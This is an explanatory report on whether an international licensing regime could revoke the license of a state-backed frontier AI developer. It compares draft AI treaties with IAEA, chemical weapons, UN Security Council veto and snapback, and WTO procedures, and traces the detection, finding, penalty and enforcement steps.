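# Could an international regime revoke the license of a state-backed frontier AI developer?

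## What would revoking a state-backed AI developer's license involve?

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Some proposals for governing advanced AI call for a licensing regime, an international agreement that would let several approved developers train frontier models under common conditions and bar all others from doing so. Revocation is the permanent withdrawal of a developer's license, while suspension is temporary.

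No international regime licenses frontier AI developers as of December 2026. Accounts of how revocation would work rely on proposals and draft texts, including a draft treaty on superintelligence, and on comparisons with bodies that police nuclear material, trade or sport.

Revoking a license is difficult when the developer has a powerful government behind it, because that government may have strong reasons to resist, while the government of a small company without political friends has little reason to. A state-backed developer, or national champion, is one that a government owns, funds, relies on or protects. Its home state is the country where it is based and whose laws and police bind it. The other members of the regime are the enforcing states, because they would have to carry out the penalty if the home state did not.

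### What a license would permit

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from four things that governments had begun to ask of AI companies: notice before a large training run, information about security, reports on big data centres, and safety test results. Each could over time become a condition of doing business. The duty to give notice of a training run could become a duty to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators already write, and later a duty to wait for the regulator's approval before starting. The regulator could also come to use test results to decide whether a company may release a model at all.

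The rules in this scheme apply when training uses more than a set amount of computing power, or compute. Belfield cites 10^26 operations as the emerging threshold and expects regulators to raise it, so that only a handful of the largest systems are ever covered. Compute is a proxy for danger, since developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

A license of this type would also give its holder access to hardware. Belfield suggests that governments let only compliant companies accumulate the very large stocks of advanced chips needed for frontier training. Revocation would then withdraw permission to train above the threshold, release new models and hold the chips. The last matters most for enforcement because chips are physical goods that the regime can withhold. A compute cutoff means denying a developer new chips, cloud access or the use of chips it already holds.

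Belfield acknowledges that the design assumes progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of compute. If better algorithms or training spread across many sites weakened that link, the design would lose much of its appeal. Even after losing the right to train, a developer could keep running the models it already has, unless the license terms forbid it.

### Who would hold the license

An international body could license the company directly, so that revocation would fall on the organisation that broke the rules. The body could remove the company from its register, but it would have no police. Only the home state could enter the company's buildings, cut off its power or prosecute its directors.

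Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed that the approval go to the state instead. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify jurisdictions and leave firms to national regulators. The mechanism runs as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards for frontier AI and set up the IAIO.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and gives a domestic regulator the job of applying them to the companies on its territory.
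3. The IAIO checks whether the state's regulation meets the standards, and certifies the jurisdiction if it does.
4. Certified states ban the import of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips and other inputs.
5. After some lead time, having these bans in national law becomes a condition of certification.

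The IAIO would be modeled on existing bodies that work through states, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short. Trager and colleagues argue that keeping foreign inspectors at a distance from companies would make states with leading labs worry less about losing industrial secrets and would let national regulators react quickly to violations. A state with little regulatory capacity could ask the IAIO to monitor firms on its behalf.

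The argument depends mostly on the fifth element, which puts the trade ban in each member's statutes. Trade sanctions usually face a collective-action problem because every state wants the violator punished but would prefer that others give up the trade. Trager and colleagues argue that a ban already in statute reverses this problem, since members would have to act together to *avoid* enforcing it. The gain is real but limited. The statutes have no effect until the IAIO withdraws a certificate, and if a large member ignored its own statute, the remedy would be to withdraw that member's certificate too. The remaining members would then face the original difficulty again, with one more large economy in violation.

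Under a certification regime, the IAIO would threaten to withdraw the home state's certificate, and the home state would revoke the developer's license under its own law to keep its access to foreign markets and chips. Belfield draws on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to propose a similar structure, in which an international agency would check each country's regulation and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Both designs put pressure on a whole country. If it lost certification, exporters who had nothing to do with the violation would lose sales, and their customers abroad would lose suppliers. A government would find that threat hard to ignore, but it might doubt that the other members would carry it out if they depend on its economy.

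Trager and colleagues also limit their scheme to civilian AI, which they define as everything except AI built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They expected the serious risks to arise first in private companies and military arms control to move slowly. Under this limit, a government could shelter its developer by taking the project under its own command, and the certifiers would have no authority to ask about it. The boundary is unclear because Trager and colleagues also describe it as a matter of how people apply the technology, and a private company can build a model that an intelligence agency then uses.

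### Degrees of state backing

The US government has come to depend on technology from an AI company that it does not own and that does not always do what it wants. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, reports in June 2026 suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, was using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency to help. Earlier in the year, the company had fought the Pentagon over two uses it refused to support, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

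Ownership is therefore a poor test of backing. It helps to separate four kinds, because each obstructs revocation differently:

- Ownership makes the home state the party that would suffer the penalty. The leading US labs were still privately owned in mid-2026, though President Trump had shown interest in public stakes in them and his administration had already taken one in the chipmaker Intel.
- Funding, in money or in kind, lets a government make good what other countries withhold. American labs look to Washington for help with chips, electricity, permits and access to foreign markets.
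- Military or intelligence reliance means that closing the developer would cost the state a capability it uses.
- Protection can exist without any of these. A government may shield a company for reasons of prestige, or because a rival country is the one complaining.

China's leading labs are largely private or quasi-private firms, but the authorities shape what they do through model registration, cybersecurity reviews, government purchasing, partnerships with state-owned enterprises and the allocation of compute. The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering". The agency that supervises the central state-owned enterprises has also pushed them to invest more in computing capacity, which puts the state close to the input that frontier developers most need. The Cairo Review reports, contrary to common belief, no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in their country's military-industrial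 complex in the way that Anthropic and OpenAI are in the American one. Many US analysts interpret the same facts differently and regard the Chinese labs as effectively nationalised.

The Chinese government allocates compute and registers models, so it could shut down a lab quickly, but it is unclear whether it would want to. In the United States, both the government's willingness and its legal authority are in doubt, although Washington did restrict access to an Anthropic model for a time in June 2026.

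### The five steps

Whoever holds the license, taking it away from an unwilling holder requires five things to happen in order.

1. Detection. Somebody has to notice that the developer has broken a condition, for example by starting a training run it did not declare. Belfield describes one method, in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditors learn whether the chip is in use and nothing about the work it is doing.
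2. A noncompliance finding. This is a formal decision that a licensee or a state has broken the rules. It is separate from any decision on punishment, and members can dispute it even when the technical evidence is good.
3. A decision on the penalty. The members choose between a warning, a suspension, revocation and doing nothing. A veto, the power of one member to stop a decision that the others support, would bite here. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, does not hold this step itself: it refers violations to the UN Security Council, which may or may not act.
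4. Execution. The home state closes the project or, if it refuses, the enforcing states apply a compute cutoff, trade bans or whatever else the agreement provides.
5. Keeping the penalty in force. Revocation is meant to be permanent, while governments change and trade bans cost money every month. The developer may also come back as a successor entity, a new or renamed organisation that continues the work with the same people, models or chips.

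A failure at any one of these ends the matter, so the threat can be no stronger than its weakest step. It is usually weaker than that. Let p1 to p5 be the chances that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones have. The chance that a violation leads to a lasting revocation is their product:

p = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5

As an illustration, if each of the five steps had an 80% chance of success, the overall chance of revocation would be about 33%. If four steps were nearly certain, at 95% each, but the vote on the penalty had only a 10% chance because a great power would probably block it, the overall chance would be about 8%. Perfecting one of the four good steps would barely change that, while doubling the chance of winning the vote would double it. Money spent on better chip monitoring would therefore do little to make revocation more likely in a regime that cannot get past a veto.

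The same calculation shows how large the penalty must be. If a developer would gain G by cheating and has a probability p of losing L through revocation, cheating is a bad bet only when p × L is greater than G. The loss must be about three times the gain if p is 33%, and more than twelve times the gain if p is 8%. A government that believes the lead in AI will decide its future security may value the gain so highly that no commercial loss would be large enough to deter it.

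A threat is credible when those making it are able and willing to carry it out and the target believes this. A coalition might control the chip supply but be unwilling to bear the consequences of using that control. Another might be willing to punish violations, but if it has never had to, it may not be believed until after one occurs. A threat to revoke a state-backed developer's license also has two targets, the company and its government. The company might be sure that the members would vote to revoke its license and still carry on if it expects its government to keep it running.

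### Where things stand in December 2026

No government has bound itself to anything like this. The United States, home to several leading developers, has no federal license to revoke. Its executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing or pre-clearance of frontier models, as The Cairo Review reports, and created a voluntary way for companies to give the government access to a model before release.

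On 29 September 2026 Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a document at the White House that calls for robust internal controls and partnerships with outside auditors. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and largely welcomes it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. The document attaches no consequences to a breach. Trump called it "morally binding", according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of to the companies' own leaders. That would at least give a government the evidence for a finding, whereas the signed document does not require auditors to share their work with anyone but the company that hired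 them.

At their Washington summit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. In the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it "AI". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep later problems from escalating.

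In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China should be able to warn each other quickly of a serious incident involving their models, and listed pre-release checks on advanced systems among the topics the US side expected to raise. China's public summary did not mention such checks. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on 17 November that nobody had said publicly who would staff the warning channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. The governments had not announced a date for the next session. Even if the channel works as Bessent described, it would serve only the first of the five steps, and only in part, since each government would be reporting on its own developers.

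Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. In the same week as the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Most licensing proposals reserve chip restrictions for rule-breakers, but Washington is already using them against a rival with which it has agreed no rules. The two leaders are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce.

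## Who decides that a licensed developer has broken the rules?

Once someone has noticed a possible violation, the members of a licensing regime need a finding of noncompliance before they can punish anyone. Existing treaties usually separate the finding from the penalty because the two decisions call for different people. Technical staff can help establish whether a training run exceeded its limit, but they have no special insight into whether the members should close a company that a great power relies on.

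The separation also lets a finding stand when members cannot agree on a punishment. Governments that accept the finding can still act alone, for example by refusing to sell the developer chips. But the accused state gets two chances to delay. The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Express Tribune, 2026) but did not report the matter to the UN Security Council until 9 September 2026 (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). A frontier AI developer could train and release several models in that time.

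A finding that a developer has broken the rules could come from technical inspectors, a political council of governments, a court or expert panel, or the national AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to test models. The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties combine inspectors with a political council.

### The nuclear procedure

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute lays down the following sequence:

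1. Inspectors check whether the state is keeping to its agreement and report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred and, if so, calls on the state to remedy it at once.
4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
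5. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, may also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority.

According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the Board can find non-compliance, call for a remedy and report the case all at once or one step at a time. Taking the steps separately can leave a gap like the one in Iran's case. The Statute is also a little unclear about who judges compliance. It makes inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance", but the duty to act covers only the non-compliance that the Board finds.

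Each Board member has one vote, and a simple majority of those present and voting is enough. No country has a veto at this stage. China and Russia voted against the September 2026 resolution on Iran, but it passed.

The IAEA's standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. Under its safeguards agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, its Board can act if the agency is "not able to verify" that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the negotiators thought inspectors were unlikely to catch a state with a weapon and did not want a standard that nobody could meet. Carlson adds that the Board still needs evidence that makes diversion more likely than not, the usual test in international fact-finding, and must give the state every reasonable opportunity to explain itself. The two tests can give different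 answers, since the agency may be unable to rule out diversion without thinking it probable. The IAEA has never agreed on a definition of non-compliance that would settle which test applies.

In practice, two rules make it easier to reach a finding against a state. If a state has failed to declare nuclear material, it must show that the failure had nothing to do with weapons. If a state's refusal to cooperate prevents inspectors from doing their job, that refusal is sufficient ground for a finding. The Board still has some discretion. It judged undeclared nuclear work in South Korea and Egypt to be very serious but made no finding against either.

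### The chemical weapons procedure

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a Technical Secretariat that employs the inspectors, an Executive Council of selected member states, and a Conference of all member states. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that doubts another's compliance can ask the Council to obtain an explanation. The Council forwards the request within 24 hours, and the accused state has ten days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the Council may have the Director-General assemble a group of experts to examine the data and write a factual report. A government whose doubts remain after 60 days can request a special session of the Conference.

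It can also demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any site on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The accuser therefore doesn't need majority support for an inspection.

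Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors report what they found and how much access they received. The Council then considers whether non-compliance occurred and whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, the Council can consider making it pay some of the costs. The Conference decides on penalties. Under Article XII, it can suspend a state's rights, recommend collective measures and take the gravest cases to the UN.

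Trapp, who spent 13 years in the OPCW's secretariat, finds in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that the treaty is vague about who determines non-compliance. Some negotiators thought each government would judge for itself, and others expected the OPCW's Executive Council to do it. Trapp infers the Council's power from its voting rule. The Council decides by a two-thirds majority of all its members, because requiring consensus could easily have blocked decisions in urgent cases.

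Two-thirds of all members is harder to reach than the IAEA's majority of those voting, because every abstention has the effect of a vote against. The IAEA resolution that reported Iran passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Under the chemical weapons rule, a board of 35 would have needed 24 votes, so the resolution would have failed by one.

According to Trapp, the system worked well until the use of sarin and chlorine in the Syrian war, when geopolitics polarised the Council and the Conference. A political council judging a disputed training run could divide along the usual geopolitical lines even more easily, because the evidence would be electricity bills and computer logs, mostly held by the accused, rather than the victims and soil samples that a chemical attack leaves.

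### Two draft councils for AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. It has drafted two agreements to prevent this. Both would ban frontier training instead of licensing it, but a licensing regime would need much the same procedures for deciding who had exceeded a limit.

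The earlier draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create an agency with a 15-seat Executive Council. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to members elected for two-year terms. The permanent members have no veto in the Executive Council. Each member has one vote, ten members make a quorum, and a majority can approve a challenge inspection or find a violation.

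The later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), reduces the council to two initial members, the United States and China. All the council's "proactive" decisions require consensus. The draft does not define "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that finding a violation is not a proactive decision, but it contains no other voting rule for the council. On the natural reading, a finding needs consensus, so either government could block one against a company from its own country. Challenge inspections also need consensus, so either government could keep inspectors away from a suspected site on its territory.

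The same two governments would have far more power over a run that the developer has declared. Runs above 10^24 operations would be banned. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. China could therefore stop a declared American run by refusing to sign, but it could not obtain a finding about an undeclared one unless the United States agreed. A technical body could order a pause if monitoring found worrying behaviour, though either government could veto the pause.

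Article XI, on disputes, is nearly identical in both drafts. A government that suspects a violation notifies the other side, the Director-General and the council. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. MIRI suggests in its annotations that even five days may be too long. If the explanation does not resolve the matter, the accuser can ask the council to adjudicate. The council can then require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures, up to military action.

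Article XI gives one body the power both to find a violation and to impose the penalty. This saves time, but a government that fears the penalty has a motive to reject the evidence. The article also sets no standard of proof, so each council member can choose its own.

The choice between the two councils depends on whom each could judge and which states would join. In the 15-seat version, eight votes could produce a finding against the United States even if all five permanent members were opposed, so a government with a leading developer would be wary of joining. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. Their council gives the two leading AI powers control from the start, so it could probably never make a finding against either of them. To compensate, their draft has each of the two run its own verification and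 receive everything the technical body collects, so each would privately judge whether the other had complied.

### Courts and safety institutes

Giving the decision to a court would take it away from governments altogether, and neither of the older treaties goes that far. Under the IAEA Statute, disputes about its interpretation or application go to the International Court of Justice if negotiation fails and the parties have not agreed on another method. Trapp explains that the chemical weapons treaty has a clause to stop states from using dispute settlement to get around its compliance procedure. So political bodies ordinarily judge compliance, and a court might be asked what a rule means.

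A court could usefully interpret the rules of an AI regime, where the wording of a compute limit could decide a case. It is less suited to deciding the whole case. Only states can be parties before the International Court of Justice, so a developer would depend on its government to defend it, and cases commonly last for years. A standing panel of technical experts with a deadline would be faster. The chemical weapons treaty's expert group is a model, although its report only informs the Executive Council.

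*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that relies on safety institutes. The institutes would set a compute threshold and test every model above it during training, with access to the model's inner workings. If they determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure that its development stopped. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models, whereas Trager and colleagues limit their scheme to civilian AI.

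Institutes know more about AI than a board of diplomats does, and the British and American ones have already tested models together. Their independence is more doubtful. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction, so other countries would have to accept its results. A government agency would then be judging a developer that its own government protects. The proposal also has no rule for when two institutes disagree. In early 2025 China had no official institute, only five organisations that together did similar work.

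### What is hard to prove

Excess compute is the easiest violation to prove. Compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they ran. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common AI processor, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. Numerical caps also avoid arguments about what words mean.

Experts still disagree about whether a limit should cover only the initial training, or also the later training that improves a finished model and the computing used to run it. Scher and colleagues would settle part of this with a separate cap of 10^23 operations on further training of older models. Their draft also presumes that any unauthorised run over the limits aims at superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent.

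Claims about dangerous capability are much harder to prove. Scholefield and colleagues describe model testing as an immature science in which rewording a prompt can change the result. The UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. The tests also cannot easily prove that a system is dangerous. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably cannot help someone make a bioweapon, but one that passes may not be able to either. The researcher Luca Righetti has suggested stronger tests, such as a controlled trial of whether a model lets non-experts build a weapon. Others want developers to show that their models are safe, which at present they could do only in part. Since neither the regulator nor the developer can prove much, the decision will often depend on who bears the burden of proof.

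Poor safety practice is also a matter of judgement. Auditors can read a company's emergency plans and interview its staff, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, but reasonable people will disagree about whether the plans are good enough, and a government defending its own developer can call the verdict a pretext. It is far easier to show that a company failed to file a declaration, deleted its logs or turned inspectors away. A regime that wanted its findings to hold up would base its license conditions on acts like these and treat them as violations even if they concealed nothing worse.

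The IAEA's "not able to verify" test would be attractive here, but an honest developer could fail it if checks on what its AI chips had computed often gave no clear answer. Methods for these checks are still new, whereas nuclear inspectors have decades of practice in accounting for material. The test is fair only if a developer that keeps the required records can be sure of clearing itself.

MIRI's drafts rely mainly on members' intelligence services for evidence, as the IAEA partly did over undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. Services often share information on condition that the recipient does not pass it on, so a council might hold evidence that it could not show to the accused. The accuser might also be the home state's chief competitor in AI, with an interest in stopping the training run. The drafts try to reduce suspicion by requiring both governments to approve the inspectors.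 They also offer whistleblowers asylum and cancel any secrecy agreements that would silence them, and testimony from a company's own engineer would be harder to dismiss than a rival's satellite photograph.

### One suspected run before each judge

Suppose a license allows training runs of up to 10^26 operations, and a rival government reports that 100,000 H100 chips at one of the developer's sites ran undeclared work for 70 days. At full speed, they could have done about 6 × 10^26 operations. Chips run slower than that in practice, and at the 50% that Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, the total would be 3 × 10^26, three times the limit. The developer replies that the chips were mostly answering customers' questions. If so, and if training used less than about 17% of the chips' full capacity, the developer kept to its license.

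| Judge | Who must be persuaded | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors alone | The inspection team and its Director General | Logs and chip records show more than 10^26 training operations |
| Board on the IAEA model | A majority of the governments voting, at most 18 of 35 | The agency could not verify that the run stayed within the limit |
| Council on the chemical weapons model | Two-thirds of all members | Non-compliance occurred, in light of the inspectors' factual report |
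| MIRI's 15-seat council | Eight members, if all vote | A violation occurred, by whatever standard each member applies |
| MIRI's US–China council | Both governments, including the developer's own | The same |
| Court | A majority of the judges | An excess run is more likely than not |
| Safety institutes | The institute with access to the model, probably the home state's | The resulting model poses an unacceptable risk |

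If the developer handed over complete logs showing 3 × 10^26 training operations, most of these judges would reach the same answer. The US–China council might not, because the home state would have to vote against its own developer. An institute might accept that the run was too large and still decide that the model was harmless.

A board and a court would also treat missing logs differently. Inspectors could report only that the records did not exist. A board using the IAEA's test could base a finding on that gap, especially since the developer had failed to declare the work and its government would therefore bear the burden of explaining it. A court would have to decide whether the gap made an excess training run probable, and it might give little weight to intelligence that the accused could not examine.

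The home state's response could matter more than any of this. Scher and colleagues' draft would require a government that discovers an excess run on its territory to halt and report it. A government that did so within the first five days could argue that it had kept its own promises even though its developer had not, and the other members would have little reason to pursue it. If it defended the developer instead, the dispute would be about the state, because the draft forbids governments to permit such runs by anyone in their jurisdiction.

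## Can a veto block the penalty?

The nuclear procedure ends at the UN Security Council, and a licensing regime that copied it would send its revocations there too. The Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions, which no technical agency can do. But the United States and China, where most leading frontier developers are based, each hold a veto. So do Russia, France (home to Mistral) and the United Kingdom (home to Google DeepMind).

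### How the Council votes

Article 27 of the United Nations Charter gives each of the Council's 15 members one vote. A procedural decision needs nine votes in favour from any members. Every other decision needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", who are the five countries just named. Read literally, that would require all five to vote yes, but in practice a permanent member vetoes a resolution only by voting against it, not by abstaining. In 2020 the Council adopted a resolution with four permanent members abstaining, according to the website of The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a standard handbook.

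A government voting on its own company has a conflict of interest, but the Charter addresses this only narrowly. A party to a dispute must abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and from similar decisions about regional settlement. This duty does not apply to sanctions, which come under Chapter VII.

Members do not always insist on the duty to abstain, even where it seems to apply. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft declaring the coming referendum in Crimea invalid. Sievers and Daws, in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*, place the draft within Chapter VI, yet no member argued at the meeting that Russia had to abstain. Ukraine complained two years later that governments "blatantly ignored" the rule.

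Two voluntary pledges, a French-Mexican initiative and a separate code of conduct, call on Security Council members not to block credible draft resolutions meant to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* notes that Russia, the United States and China, the most frequent users of the veto, have not agreed to them. Neither pledge would cover an oversized training run.

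### A veto against the monitors

Russia showed in March 2024 that a permanent member of the Security Council can weaken the enforcement of a penalty without repealing it. For 14 years the Council had unanimously renewed a panel of experts that investigated breaches of the UN sanctions on North Korea. This time 13 members voted for renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

Russia's representative called the panel biased and the sanctions out of date. Russia had wanted to tie the renewal to a one-year time limit on the sanctions. The American representative said Russia cast the veto because the panel had begun to report Russia's own violations. South Korea's representative, who said Russia was obtaining North Korean munitions and missiles for its war in Ukraine, compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught. Both accounts appear in the United Nations' *Security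 Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*.

The sanctions survived because they have no end date. Repealing them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The panel's mandate did have an end date, so one veto was enough to close the panel on 30 April 2024. A veto protects whatever will happen if the Council does nothing. An AI regime with permanent rules but inspectors on yearly mandates would have the same weakness, because a home state could leave the rules in place and block the inspectors' renewal, so that nobody reported a breach.

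Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team in October 2024. It has published two reports, one on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia and one on North Korea's use of cyber operations to evade sanctions. The *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* from Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, says some members appear to feel that the team lacks the authority of a body the Council created. North Korea says the world cannot recognise a team formed outside the UN (The Standard's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity KCNA says*). A substitute like this can keep producing evidence, but it gives a government that dislikes the evidence an easy reason to reject it.

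### Snapback

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran turned the same property of the veto to their advantage. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. The Western governments wanted the sanctions back if Iran cheated, and they expected Russia or China to veto any new resolution to that effect. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore contained a procedure known as snapback. UN News (2025) sets out how it works:

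1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by another.
2. Within 30 days the Council votes on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
3. If the draft fails, the old sanctions return without any further decision.

The Security Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions relief, so its supporters need nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States, Britain or France can defeat the draft alone. Russia and China cannot veto the return of sanctions, because it requires no resolution. This rule is a lapse by default, in which a permission ends or a penalty begins unless members vote otherwise.

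France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the draft to continue the relief got four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against and two abstentions. It was five votes short, so the Western permanent members did not need their vetoes to block it. A week later a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the deal for six months failed by the same count (Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025)). The sanctions returned on 27 September, 30 days after the notice.

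Russia and China say that this never legally happened. One of their objections, reported by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), is that the Europeans bypassed the deal's own 35-day dispute process. Britain's representative replied that the resolution required only that a participant give notice of significant non-performance. Russia also argued that the three governments had themselves broken the deal, and China blamed Iran's later breaches on the American withdrawal in 2018. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports these exchanges.

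They also rely on the date the resolution was due to expire, 18 October 2025. Russia maintains that the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme ended then (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)). This argument depends on the others, because a valid snapback would have restored the old sanctions three weeks before that date. The UN Secretariat accepted that the sanctions had returned and put the sanctions list back online.

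States have already disputed who may trigger snapback. In 2020 the United States tried to use it to restore UN sanctions on Iran, though it had left the nuclear deal two years earlier. Most Security Council members replied that the United States no longer had the right, and the sanctions did not return.

### What Russia and China did next

Snapback is a mechanism "that cannot be blocked", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. That was true of the decision to reimpose UN sanctions on Iran, but carrying it out depended on a sanctions committee and a new panel of experts, both of which worked by consensus.

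For a year the Council could not agree on the panel's members (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). In April 2026 Russia and China also apparently opposed an American request to update the sanctions list, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*. The majority could still hold meetings, because the veto does not apply to procedural matters such as the agenda. Russia forced votes in March and June on whether to meet and lost both 11 to two, so the Council could debate, but it still had no working committee.

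The dispute then spread to the Council's annual choice of committee chairs, on which its members could not agree in 2026. In August the ten elected members and five incoming ones called the delay the longest in the Council's history. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, described the delay as Russian retaliation for snapback, with China's implicit support (Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). The North Korea committee also had no chair.

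On 10 September, the day after the IAEA's Board reported Iran, Russia's ambassador said that Moscow would not allow sanctions on Iran "under any circumstances" (The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026)). On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year, which had 11 votes in favour and two abstentions. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reported that France was considering a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one for North Korea. By 1 October the United States was pushing for such a team (Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

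Russia may also be ignoring the sanctions. A US government editorial published by VOA accuses it of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of the restored arms embargo. Russia denies that the embargo exists.

Snapback still froze Iranian assets abroad and gave every government that wanted to act a legal basis to do it, which an ordinary vote could not have done. But governments that did not want to act had a legal argument for staying out. Revoking a license this way would probably stop the developer's business only with the countries that supported the revocation.

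A licensing regime could apply lapse by default more broadly and let every license expire after a year unless the members renew it. If renewal required consensus, each government could veto the licenses of its competitors' developers. China could refuse to renew OpenAI's license and the United States could refuse to renew DeepSeek's, whether or not either company had broken a rule. Resolution 2231 limited this danger by requiring an accusation first, but it let the accuser decide whether a breach had occurred. An AI version would be harder to abuse if the countdown to lapse could start only after inspectors found a breach.

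### Rulings that stand unless everyone objects

The World Trade Organization (WTO) goes further. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, an independent panel hears the case, and its report takes effect unless the members decide by consensus not to adopt it. The winner would have to join that consensus, so adoption is practically automatic. Lawyers call this reverse or negative consensus. Before 1995, the losing government could block a ruling against itself.

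The same rule covers the penalty. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, and the members can refuse only by consensus. Retaliation may not exceed the harm the violation caused. The United States, the European Union and China have all accepted this system for cases against themselves, so great powers will sometimes give up a veto over penalties. Giving up a veto is easier when the worst outcome is a limited tariff. Losing a leading AI developer would be a far greater loss, and a proportionate penalty would be hard to calculate.

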